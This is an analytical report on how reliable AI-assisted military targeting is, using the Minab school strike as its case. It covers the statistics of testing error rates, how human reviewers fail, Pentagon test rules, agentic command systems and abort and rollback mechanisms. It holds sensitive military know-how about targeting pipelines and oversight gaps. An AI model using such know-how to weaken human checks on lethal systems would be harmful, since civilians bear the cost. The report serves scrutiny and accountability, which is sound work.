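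Five reviews give strong protection against error if each reviewer has separate evidence. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing that a site is no longer military. If those chances are independent, a mistake gets past all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if all five rely on the same database entry and it is wrong, the fifth reviewer is no more likely to notice than the first. The reviewers at Minab seem to have been much closer to the second situation.

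AI's role in the Minab school strike remains disputed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. The two accounts are compatible, because the reported problem was what people expected of the software. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

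If both are right, some officers were relying on a check that the manufacturer didn't think it had promised. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the function told Bloomberg it had already found some anomalies.

No public evidence establishes that a model mistook the school for a military building. The reports that Claude helped identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day don't show that the school was one of them. The site had been in the database for years, so planners could have found it without any AI.

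Staff cuts removed another check. Civilian-harm teams map where civilians live and gather, which a database listing a site as military doesn't show, and they might have noticed a playground. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school.

### Pace and review time

The 2,000 targets in 96 hours in the Grok declaration average out to one every 2.9 minutes. In the first 24 hours of the war, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets, an average interval of less than a minute and a half. These figures measure how often strikes happened, though critics can easily mistake them for the time a person spent on each target.

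The average review time per target is the number of review teams multiplied by the hours each team worked, divided by the number of targets. A single team working around the clock would have had 2.9 minutes for each of the 2,000 targets, while fifty teams working in parallel would have had almost two and a half hours. Nobody outside the military knows how many teams there were, so the pace of the strikes doesn't show whether review was careful.

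Analysts also prepare files on many targets long before a war, so an officer may need only a few minutes to approve a strike on an air base that several people have studied for weeks. But these files help only if someone checks that they are still accurate, as Minab shows. Ten minutes with last week's satellite image may be more useful than a file that took 40 hours to prepare in 2014.

There is some evidence that time was short in Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Zee News reports that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. That work included checking whether targets fitted the operation's aims, and it isn't clear how much of the time saved came from verification. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026)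 cites former officials who said that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Their view is plausible, but they didn't offer a measurement.

The military could settle this question with the kind of records that the hypothetical approval required, plus the time each reviewer spent on a file and the age of the newest item in it. It would also need to count the targets that reviewers rejected or sent back at each stage. If reviewers never reject anything, it is more likely that nobody is really checking than that the nominations are all excellent.

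An average review time would not be enough, because it can hide very short reviews. If reviewers spent 5 minutes on each of 1,800 targets and more than four hours on each of the other 200, the average would be 30 minutes, but civilians near the 1,800 targets would have been protected by only a five-minute check.

Casualty figures can't replace these records. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair challenge to those who claim it did. But civilian deaths can rise because a force attacks more often or fights in cities, even if its reviewers make fewer mistakes per target. Judging the reviewers would require comparing similar strikes with and without the software.

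### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to examine the evidence if they are to add protection. In the aircraft experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both less time and a more obscured picture, so the effect of time alone is unclear. How much time reviewers need depends on the target, and a commander who can't give them that time should send them fewer targets.

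Extra review time helps little without independent information. An officer who spent an hour rereading the Minab database entry would have become more confident without learning anything new. He needed a recent image, the analyst's 2019 note or a phone call to someone who knew the town. Palantir's new function could help if it draws on sources other than the record it is checking. A second language model or a second officer reading the same file would probably repeat the mistake.

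The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, even when a senior officer is in a hurry. The alerts before the Minab strike apparently worked, but commanders could set them aside. A stricter system would block a strike on any target with an unresolved alert until a named officer had written down why it should go ahead, with an exception for forces under fire. Commanders could have delayed striking a building that had been in the database for ten years until they had a new photograph.

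Finally, someone has to measure how often the reviewers catch mistakes. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting false images of weapons among the scans of real bags and recording how many the screeners notice. A targeting unit could plant wrong flags in the same way, preferably in exercises or recorded cases so that none could reach a pilot. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the commander could expect them to approve about 40 of the screening system's 99 wrong flags. If they also approved all 100 correct flags, there would be roughly 140 approved attacks, of which about 29% would be unlawful.

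The unit would also have to include correct flags in the test, because a reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The errors need to resemble the ones that happen in war. If the test consists of blurry farm trucks, the commander will learn little from a good score about whether reviewers catch errors caused by old records. The unit should include some buildings that the database lists as military but that have since become schools or clinics, and give reviewers only the sources they would have on an ordinary shift. If reviewers approve nearly all of these buildings as targets, the commander will know he has to improve their sources before he relies on their approval.

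## How much testing would show that a targeting system is reliable enough?

A commander also needs to know how often the software raises wrong flags, because reviewers can approve only the ones it raises. If a system makes no errors in 299 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without an error. These figures apply only to conditions like those in the test. The Pentagon's public rules don't set a maximum error rate for targeting systems.

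### Wrong flags, missed targets and precision

A false positive is a non-target that the software flags, such as a farm truck it labels as a launcher. A missed target is a launcher or other real target that the software fails to flag. Testers measure false positives with the false-positive rate, the share of non-targets that the software flags, and missed targets with recall, the share of real targets that it flags. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on both rates and on how common targets are.

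So far the hypothetical screening system has found every target and wrongly flagged only 1% of everything else. Suppose a stricter test shows that it finds 90 of the 100 lawful targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects. It would then raise 585 flags, 90 right and 495 wrong, for a precision of about 15%. Under the 15-minute rule in the hypothetical approval, checking them all would take 19 analysts a total of 146 hours a day. If those analysts followed wrong advice as rarely as the West Point cadets did, they would still approve about 41 wrong flags. If they also approved all 90 right ones, nearly a third of the approved attacks would be unlawful.

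The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, defines accuracy as the percentage of classifications that a model gets right. By that definition, this system is about 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of 10,000 objects correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, because only 1% of the objects are targets. An accuracy figure for targeting software is therefore close to useless without precision and recall, and the manual requires test strategies to include all three.

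The share of screened objects that are lawful targets, here 1%, is called the base rate. It determines precision together with the other two rates:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

In the example, that is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15.

A test will badly overstate precision if targets make up a larger share of the test images than of what the system sees in the field. If testers assemble 1,000 images of launchers and 1,000 of other vehicles, the same software will correctly flag 900 launchers and wrongly flag 50 other vehicles, so its precision will appear to be about 95%. The testers' figures for recall and false positives would still be valid. They could use those figures to calculate precision in the field if they knew the base rate there, but in a new war they may have to guess it.

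An army can trade one kind of mistake for the other by changing the score at which the software raises a flag. With a higher cut-off, the system might find 70 of the 100 launchers and wrongly flag 50 other objects. Its precision would rise to 58%, and four analysts could check all 120 flags. But it would miss 30 launchers a day instead of 10, some of which might fire on the army's own troops or on a city. Testers can measure this trade-off, but someone else has to decide which mistakes are worse.

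Getting both at once requires much better software. To find 90 targets a day with 90% precision, the system could raise only 10 wrong flags, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, or one-fiftieth of the rate in the example.

### What a clean record proves

In each trial, testers check the software's answer against one they know to be right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 299 independent trials would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Testers who see no errors in 299 trials can therefore reject an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what they knew about the software beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

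If a system makes no errors in testing, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on its error rate, at 95% confidence. Thirty trials without an error therefore rule out only error rates above about 10%, even though such a run may look impressive in a demonstration.

Errors during the test raise the number of trials needed:

| Errors in the test | Trials to support a rate below 1% | Trials to support a rate below 0.1% |
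|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 299 trials, see one error and then extend the test to 473 trials, the software gets a second chance to pass. A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Repeated attempts cause a larger problem. Suppose a company submits 14 versions of its software, each with a true error rate of 1%, and testers run a fresh 299-trial test on each. The chance that at least one version passes is about 51%. An army that hears only about the version that passed will think the evidence is much stronger than it is, so testers should record the failed attempts too.

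The objects needed for a test depend on the claim being tested. To show that the software flags fewer than 0.1% of non-targets, testers need 2,995 objects that are not targets, and a single day's screening contains three times that many. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of launchers, they need 299 launchers. A country may not have pictures of that many enemy launchers, and the pictures it has may show the same few vehicles repeatedly. A claim about missed targets is therefore often harder to support than one about wrong flags, even when the error rate is the same.

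This arithmetic doesn't determine what error rate is acceptable. An army should choose the rate first, based on the consequences of errors, and then work out how large the test must be. If it attacked 2,000 targets, the number in the Grok declaration, an error rate of 1% would mean 20 wrong attacks and a rate of 0.1% would mean two. If the army starts with the images it already has, it will be tempted to accept whatever error rate a test on those images can demonstrate.

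### When 299 trials count for fewer

The calculation assumes that each trial gives new information. Three hundred frames from one drone video of one truck are closer to one trial than to three hundred, because software that recognises the truck in the first frame will probably recognise it in the next.

Statisticians use a correction called the design effect to estimate how much information is lost when test results are correlated. Suppose testers take 30 images from each of ten flights, and the results within a flight have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.5, or 15.5, so the 300 images provide about as much information as 19 independent trials. If the software gets all of them right, the testers can rule out error rates above roughly 15%, rather than the 1% they could rule out with 300 independent trials. Flying 300 separate flights would solve the problem but cost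 much more.

Unrepresentative trials are a worse problem than too few trials, because running more of the same kind doesn't help. Imagine software that is wrong 0.5% of the time by day and 10% of the time at night. A test with 10,000 daylight images would measure the 0.5% precisely. But if a fifth of a military unit's work is at night, the software's overall error rate will be 2.4%, nearly five times the rate measured in the test.

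Testers could require a separate result for each combination of conditions. Two kinds of terrain, two sensors, and day and night make eight combinations, and supporting an error rate below 1% in each would take at least 2,392 error-free trials. Adding snow, dust and camouflage would soon make the number of trials unmanageable. An army could pool conditions it has good reason to think are similar, or restrict approval to the combinations it has tested.

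Testers also face a trade-off between realism and knowing the right answer. On a test range, they know which vehicles are launchers because they parked them there, but the range is more orderly than a war. Images from a war are realistic, but often nobody knows for certain what was in them. If testers treat an analyst's opinion as the correct answer, they measure how often the software agrees with the analyst, and a mistake that both make will be counted as correct.

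Finally, an enemy who learns what the software looks for can change his vehicles or build decoys. Trials run before the change, however many there are, cannot show how the software will perform afterwards. Results from a war against an adaptive enemy should therefore expire sooner than results from a task like reading printed serial numbers.

### Maven's published accuracy

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy still come from early testing reported by Just Security, in which Maven correctly identified 60% of tanks, falling to 30% in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts. Engineers have presumably replaced the models several times since, and no newer accuracy figure seems to be public. The early figures are therefore not evidence that Maven is unreliable today or that it has improved.

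They are hard to interpret even as a historical record. If "60%" is recall, the software missed 40% of the tanks, and the figure doesn't show how many farm trucks it labeled as tanks. If it is precision, 40% of its tank labels were wrong. The uncertainty also depends on the number of images. With 50 images, a score of 60% would be compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 74%.

The lower score in snow is probably the most useful result. It shows that one system's score can halve when the weather changes, so testers would need to report the test conditions with any newer figure.

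### Comparing software with people

One possible standard is that software should be no worse than the people who would otherwise do the job. One of the Senate bills that Just Security compares would require this of AI systems used to apply force. Under this standard, no one has to name an acceptable error rate. It also seems fair, because more people would die if militaries refused software that makes fewer mistakes than humans do.

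Large differences are easy to detect. If the software's true error rate were 40% and the analysts' 16%, as in the early Maven figures, about 50 cases for each side would usually reveal the gap. But once the software is nearly as good as the analysts, the test has to be much bigger. To separate an error rate of 14% from one of 16%, testers need about 5,000 cases for each side, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The usual formula, with p₁ and p₂ for the two error rates, is

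n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Giving both sides the same images can reduce the number, because an image that is hard for everyone then doesn't distort the comparison.

A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the software is as good as the analysts, because the test may have had too few cases to detect that the software is worse. A proper test of whether the software is "no worse" starts by setting a margin, which is the largest increase in the error rate that the testers would tolerate. For example, if analysts are wrong 16% of the time and the margin is two percentage points, the testers need about 4,200 cases for the software and 4,200 for the analysts to have an 80% chance of showing that equally accurate software is within the margin.

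All of this requires knowing how often people are wrong, which nobody measures well in war. On 29 August 2021, an American drone struck a white Toyota in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed the car for about eight hours and believed it carried a bomb. The driver worked for an American aid organisation and had been loading water containers. The Pentagon defended the strike, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it righteous. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists examined video of the driver's day and interviewed his family and colleagues.

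A human error rate calculated on 1 September would have counted the Kabul strike as a success. The mistake was discovered because the capital was full of journalists who could reach the house. A similar mistake in a remote village might never be recorded, so recorded errors give a minimum for the human error rate, not a reliable estimate.

Investigating a random sample of strikes on the ground would give a better estimate of the human error rate. If investigators examined 300 strikes and found 48 mistakes, the estimate would be about 16%, with a plausible range from 12% to 20%. Software with a measured error rate of 14% might be better or worse than people.

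The comparison also depends on which people the software is compared with and the conditions they work under. The Kabul crew was working three days after a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American troops, and expected another attack. Software would have to perform better to match a rested analyst with a clear photograph than to match that crew. Testers should give both the people and the software the cases, time and information that they would have in the field.

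Software with the same error rate as people can still cause more wrong attacks if it selects more targets. According to Just Security, the US selected about ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as it could have processed before Maven. If people and software were both wrong 10% of the time, people selecting 100 targets would make 10 mistakes, and software selecting 1,000 would make 100. Whether the additional mistakes are acceptable depends on the military value of the additional strikes, which the "no worse than a human" standard does not include.

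Tests of decision-support software are more useful when they compare analysts who use it with analysts who don't, because even good software can make analysts less careful.

### How the Pentagon tests AI

American weapons go through two main kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical requirements, for example whether a classifier recognises launchers in a set of images. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions, and testers judge whether the unit can do its job. A classifier may pass developmental testing but fail operational testing because analysts can't keep up with what it flags. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with how a system performs in operations.

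The 2024 manual sets the requirements for operational testing. For developmental testing, the testers have published guidebooks, including the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set requirements for testers and guidebooks explain how to meet them.

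The manual matters for decision support because it applies to "AI-enabled" systems that the department acquires, not only to weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not cover most software like Maven, but the manual seems to cover Maven's image classifiers now that Maven is a program of record. A lawyer could dispute this, because the manual refers to AI that enables "autonomous decision-making".

Its most valuable requirement is that testers keep a set of images that developers never see. Developers train a model on one set, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers. The testers' own set must contain no image from the other three. It must include unfamiliar and faulty inputs as well as ordinary ones, and should grow over time. Without it, a company could tune its software until it passed, and the score would be little evidence of how the software performs on new images.

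Operational testers must also evaluate the people and the software together, including users' workload, whether they can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Planting wrong flags would be a good way to test whether they notice. Once the system is in service, testers must support monitoring, including ways to switch the system off or return to an earlier version.

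The manual doesn't set a numerical threshold. A model must reach the "required performance metrics", which each program sets for itself, much as Directive 3000.09 leaves officials to decide what is acceptable for each weapon. A program under pressure could therefore choose a threshold that its software already meets, and outsiders can't tell whether this has happened unless the Pentagon publishes the figure.

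The manual also excludes generative AI, the category that includes Claude and Grok, until test procedures for it mature. It therefore seems to cover the yellow box an object detector draws around a truck but not a language model's summary of why the truck matters, even when both appear on the same screen. Despite this exclusion, it tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

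The Department of Defense's developmental-testing office acknowledges on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that testing methods are still emerging.

### Tests for protected emblems and civilians

High overall accuracy can hide the most serious mistakes. If a test contains 10,000 vehicles and three are ambulances, software that calls every ambulance a troop carrier loses only 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. Testers need enough ambulances to measure the error rate for them separately. To support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the software mistakes fewer than 1% of marked ambulances for military vehicles, they would need 299 independent cases with no mistakes.

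Medical vehicles and buildings may display a red cross, red crescent or red crystal. The test should include emblems that are dusty, partly hidden, seen at an angle or photographed at night. Thermal cameras record heat instead of colour, so a painted cross may not show up in their images. The Department of Defense manual allows synthetic data in the independent test set and simulation for rare and dangerous situations. Both could supply many of these cases, but testers would still need real images to check that the synthetic ones resemble them.

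A hospital remains protected even if it has no emblem on its roof, so the test should include unmarked clinics and schools as well as buildings that display the emblem. The evidence that a building is a school may be a playground or a crowd of children every morning, and a single image taken at noon would not show the crowd.

When software is used to detect civilians, missing them is the more dangerous mistake, because people may die, whereas a false detection may delay a lawful attack. Suppose planners check 1,000 buildings, 200 of which contain civilians, and the software detects civilians in 90% of those 200. It would show 20 buildings with civilians inside as clear. An officer who reads "no civilians detected" as "no civilians" would approve attacks that he might otherwise have stopped.

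Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a chosen distance of a proposed target. It always checks the US military's No Strike List of protected sites, and users can add other sources because that list can be out of date. Another Palantir application uses AI to scan photos, videos and reports for signs of civilians. The company demonstrated both, but the article contains no figures on how many civilians or civilian buildings they find.

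Testers could run the tool in a region where ground surveys have mapped every school and clinic, and count how many it finds, first with the No Strike List alone and then with the additional sources. They should also vary the search distance, since a 100-metre search won't find a school 150 metres away. A test that takes its correct answers from the same list the tool searches would give the tool a perfect score and miss a case like Minab.

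According to Just Security, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence. A convincing test would include people who arrive after the software has scanned the area, because civilian harm depends on who is there when the weapon lands.

### The independent test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in use or in tests. The office is independent of the armed services, whose own agencies carry out most operational tests. It approves test plans for major programs, evaluates the results and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. For targeting software, it could ask whether 300 test images were really 300 independent trials, which a program manager under deadline pressure may prefer not to ask.

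In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), which puts the previous staff at 94. A letter from critics in Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites a larger cut, from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The starting figures differ mainly because the first counts people and the second counts authorised posts.

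The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, but there are now almost six programs for each civilian post, up from about two. The reorganisation also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that managed the Pentagon's test data. For roughly two months, staff had trouble overseeing programs because they couldn't access the data.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Some of the remaining staff lacked the expertise to oversee their programs. GAO concluded that forces were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. This finding concerns a risk and isn't evidence that the office has already missed a particular fault. The audit figures don't show how well anyone tested Maven.

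Fast-track programs are another gap. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on one rapid acquisition route, and GAO was concerned that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational tests. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that GAO suggested Congress consider adding these projects to the office's legal mandate. Directive 3000.09 requires testing regardless of the acquisition route, but only for weapons, so fast-tracked targeting software could fall outside both the directive and the office's oversight.

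The public has also lost access to the results. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Pentagon identity card to read them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) repeats an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for new reports but less convincing for old ones, which any foreign government could have downloaded years ago.

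### Systems that take several steps

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, so trials are fairly easy to count. Newer command software, which developers call agentic, is harder to test because it works towards a goal in several steps and chooses which databases to search and which tools to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" throughout.

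Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods can support promises like that. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them and concluded that agentic systems weaken all eight. The figure of 299 rests on one of these assumptions, that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process.

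Each step in an agent's work affects the next. If an agent took ten steps, got each right 99% of the time and could not recover from an error, about 90% of its runs would succeed. That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but an agent that misreads a report in step two may search for the wrong vehicle in steps three to ten. Testers therefore have to count whole runs, so thirty runs of ten steps count as at most 30 trials rather than 300.

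An agent with a memory may also change between runs without a software update. Richard and colleagues describe a system that keeps the picture of a maritime area up to date as one watch officer relieves another. It passes on its own inferences along with the observations, and the new officer can't tell which is which. The system no longer behaves as it did when it was tested, but its version number hasn't changed, so the usual rules don't require another test. Wiping its memory would restore the tested version but remove what makes it useful.

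Sampling is difficult as well. Testers normally sort cases into groups and try a few from each, assuming the rest will turn out the same way. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes to move two units, one that does maintenance and one that is screening the main attack, which begins in an hour. A tester who grouped both proposals under "reassign a unit" and tried only the maintenance one would miss that the agent was about to expose the attacking force.

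Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims with mature methods. They could establish how much an agent's results vary between runs, or that the software blocks certain actions. The force would then keep monitoring the agent in service, and the evidence would expire after a set period or a specified event, even if nobody had changed the software. An army might, for example, approve an agent for 90 days to gather documents about a proposed target, while the software prevents it from adding anything to the target list.

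These conclusions come from the published record and interviews with experts, not from trials of an agent, and armed forces may have better methods that they keep secret. Still, the problem with independence isn't specific to any one product. Anyone who claims an error rate below 1% for an agent should be able to show 299 error-free runs that didn't share a memory, or explain why fewer are enough.

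## Which targeting errors can be undone, and what does that imply for unsupervised use?

If an agent completed 299 independent runs without an error, that would be good evidence that it is wrong less than 1% of the time. It wouldn't show that a force can safely act on the agent's output without a human check, because that also depends on how much harm an error would do. An agent that picks the wrong shed for a drone to photograph wastes ten minutes of flying, while one that picks the wrong shed to bomb may kill a family.

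Most targeting errors can be undone before a weapon hits if somebody notices them in time. If an army wants to remove a human check, it therefore needs to know how often the remaining staff would notice errors and how long they would take.

### Errors at each step of the targeting cycle

The time left to correct an error depends heavily on whether the strike is planned or hurried, so these are rough estimates.

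| Step | Typical error | Who could notice | Time left to correct it | Cost of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The software misses a launcher | An analyst using another sensor | Until the launcher fires or moves | Another search |
| Identify | The software labels a farm truck as a launcher | An analyst with a second image | Days before a planned strike, minutes before a hurried one | A few minutes of checking |
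| Nominate | An analyst lists the wrong building | Whoever maintains the target list | Until the strike, though copies may spread sooner | Deleting one entry, or tracing every copy |
| Validate | A reviewer relies on an old record | A second reviewer with separate evidence | Until the strike | A new image and perhaps a day's delay |
| Choose the weapon | Planners underestimate the blast | A weapons specialist | Until launch | A new calculation or a smaller weapon |
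| Approve | A commander overlooks a clinic next door | A lawyer, or staff watching the site | Minutes to hours | An order to stop |
| Strike | Civilians arrive after launch | The crew watching the video | Seconds for a short-range missile, an hour or more for some cruise missiles | A wasted missile and lost surprise |
| Assess | Staff record a school as a destroyed military building | Imagery analysts, journalists or residents | None for the victims, but perhaps enough to prevent a repeat | A full investigation |

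There can be very little time to stop a missile in flight. CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA warned of civilians at the site of the Kabul drone strike only seconds before the missile hit, too late to stop it. Cruise missiles can allow more time. The US Navy says operators can redirect recent versions of the Tomahawk in flight, and at about 880 kilometres an hour a long flight takes over an hour. Two Tomahawks hit the school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, which was quick by most standards but too late to help the people in the school.

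Some errors occur before the software examines anyone. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) distinguishes several decisions that can each lead to an attack on a civilian. Lawyers decide which classes of people are lawful targets, and staff then decide how to sort people into those classes and which features to use. The system then classifies individuals, and someone still has to identify and locate the right person. Wolf argues that attackers must take precautions at all of these stages, not only when an operator looks at a name.

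Suppose the lawyers wrongly include an armed group's civilian clerks in the class of lawful targets. The software could then label every clerk a lawful target and still score perfectly in testing. Correcting the definition before the software is used would take one meeting, but a month into its use, staff might have to find and withdraw thousands of names.

### Errors that spread

An analyst can correct a wrong database entry in a minute, but other staff may already have copied it. If the error has spread to six databases and a correction has a 90% chance of reaching each one independently, the chance that the correction reaches all six is 53% (0.9⁶).

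The record for the Minab school was wrong for more than eight years. Satellite images show that builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances separating the school from the military base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted walls. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but the note never reached that record. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff later entered the site into Maven with its old military classification, and that it became a recommended target for the first day of the war. Somebody could have corrected the mistake by editing the record at any time before the missiles arrived, but the strike itself could not be undone.

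Copies of an old entry can also lead someone to undo its correction. Suppose a language model summarises the old entry in a briefing, and an analyst cites the briefing in a target file. Deleting the entry wouldn't change the briefing or the file, and someone who reads them might restore the entry.

### A simple model of uncorrected errors

An illustrative model shows how correction changes the significance of an error rate:

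uncorrected errors = volume × error rate × chance that nobody catches the error in time

In the stricter test, the screening system wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,900 objects that were not lawful targets, or 495 a day. If reviewers catch 90% of these before a strike, about 50 wrong attacks a day remain (9,900 × 0.05 × 0.10). If they catch 50%, about 248 remain with the same software. Assuming reviewers also approve all 90 correct flags, 35% of the attacks would be wrong in the first case and 73% in the second.

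The same model gives a minimum standard for removing the reviewers. If they catch 90% of wrong flags, the software without them would need a false-positive rate of 0.5% instead of 5% to keep wrong attacks at 50 a day. Testers would need 598 error-free trials on non-targets to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.5%. Fifty wrong attacks a day would still be appalling, so matching the reviewers' performance wouldn't be enough to justify removing them.

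If each flag only sends a drone to take another photograph, the 495 errors might waste about 83 hours of flying a day. The army would have good reason to buy better software, but it could tolerate the error rate in the meantime.

The time available before a strike matters as much as the reviewers' skill. If staff discovered half of the remaining errors each hour, they would catch 94% of the 495 errors in four hours, leaving about 31. In five minutes they would catch 6%, leaving about 467. This assumption is generous because it implies that people eventually find every error, including those in files that nobody opens.

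### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive. Lawyers generally read this as covering the people who carry out the attack as well as those who planned it. The ICRC's study of customary law includes the same duty, so in the ICRC's view it also binds the United States. *Precautions in attack*, an entry in the ICRC's online casebook, notes that what the duties of precaution mean in practice often remains controversial.

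When AI is used in targeting, it may be unclear when a mistake has become "apparent". A pilot who sees children run into a courtyard has to break off the attack. If a new image lowers the software's confidence that a truck is a launcher from 95% to 40%, an officer who sees the new score should suspend the attack and check. But if nobody is watching the score, the mistake arguably hasn't become apparent to anyone.

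On that reading, an army could avoid the duty to cancel by not checking for new information. It would still have a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and arranging for someone to see a falling score is usually feasible. Unsupervised use therefore requires a way for new information to stop an attack, either automatically or by alerting a person.

Critics of the Minab strike have focused on verification. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) described the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, UN investigators concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reports. Public accounts do not suggest that anyone realised, while the missiles were in the air, that the building was a school, so the duty to cancel the attack probably could not have helped.

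The strike did matter for later attacks, however, because a force that learns its database lists a school as a military compound has reason to distrust other old entries. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that staff completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week. The third stage, in which analysts examine all relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Central Command had also limited investigators to interviewing a handful of officers, although the information might have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran.

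A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two couldn't run at the same time. Another source said they could have. The official's explanation might account for the missing review, but it doesn't explain why so few officers could learn from the interviews.

### Abort functions, delays, expiry dates and rollback

Under the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, a weapon must stop or ask the operator for input if it can't finish an attack within its limits of time and area. The directive also lists jamming among the causes of failure. An enemy who jams the radio link can block an order to abort, so designers must decide what the weapon does when it loses contact.

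If the enemy jams the link to the operator, a drone that attacks unless the operator stops it will go ahead. A drone that needs fresh confirmation in the last minute will break off, which means the enemy can protect launchers with a jammer. The army could reasonably require confirmation near a town and do without it in an empty valley.

A delay between approval and launch gives staff another chance to object. If they discover half of the remaining errors each hour, a 15-minute delay would stop about 8 of the 50 wrong attacks that the better reviewers approved. It would stop none if the staff had all moved on to the next target.

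To guard against outdated information, an entry on the target list could expire after a year, or sooner for a building in a growing town, unless someone confirms it with new evidence. The system has to block strikes on expired entries, because commanders can set a warning aside, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

The army should also spread the expiry dates over the year, so that staff who must confirm 1,000 entries annually can check four each working day. If all 1,000 expire in the week before a war, staff will be tempted to confirm them without looking.

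Logs and rollback limit the damage from faulty software or data. The Pentagon's AI principles require the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. But switching off a classifier, or restoring last month's version, doesn't remove the trucks it has already put on the target list. Staff need a log of which model version and which sources each entry relied on. If they discover that version 5 mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, they can use the log to suspend every entry that relied on it.

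### Evidence that errors can be undone

A vendor may state that operators can abort an attack or delete an entry. Before relying on these features, an army needs to know how often operators use them successfully under realistic conditions.

Detection time is a useful measurement. Testers could plant errors at different steps in an exercise and record when someone notices each one. The results have to include errors that nobody found. If staff found 60 of 100 planted errors in an average of ten minutes and missed the other 40, reporting only the average would be badly misleading. Testers should compare each detection time with the time that would have remained before a real strike.

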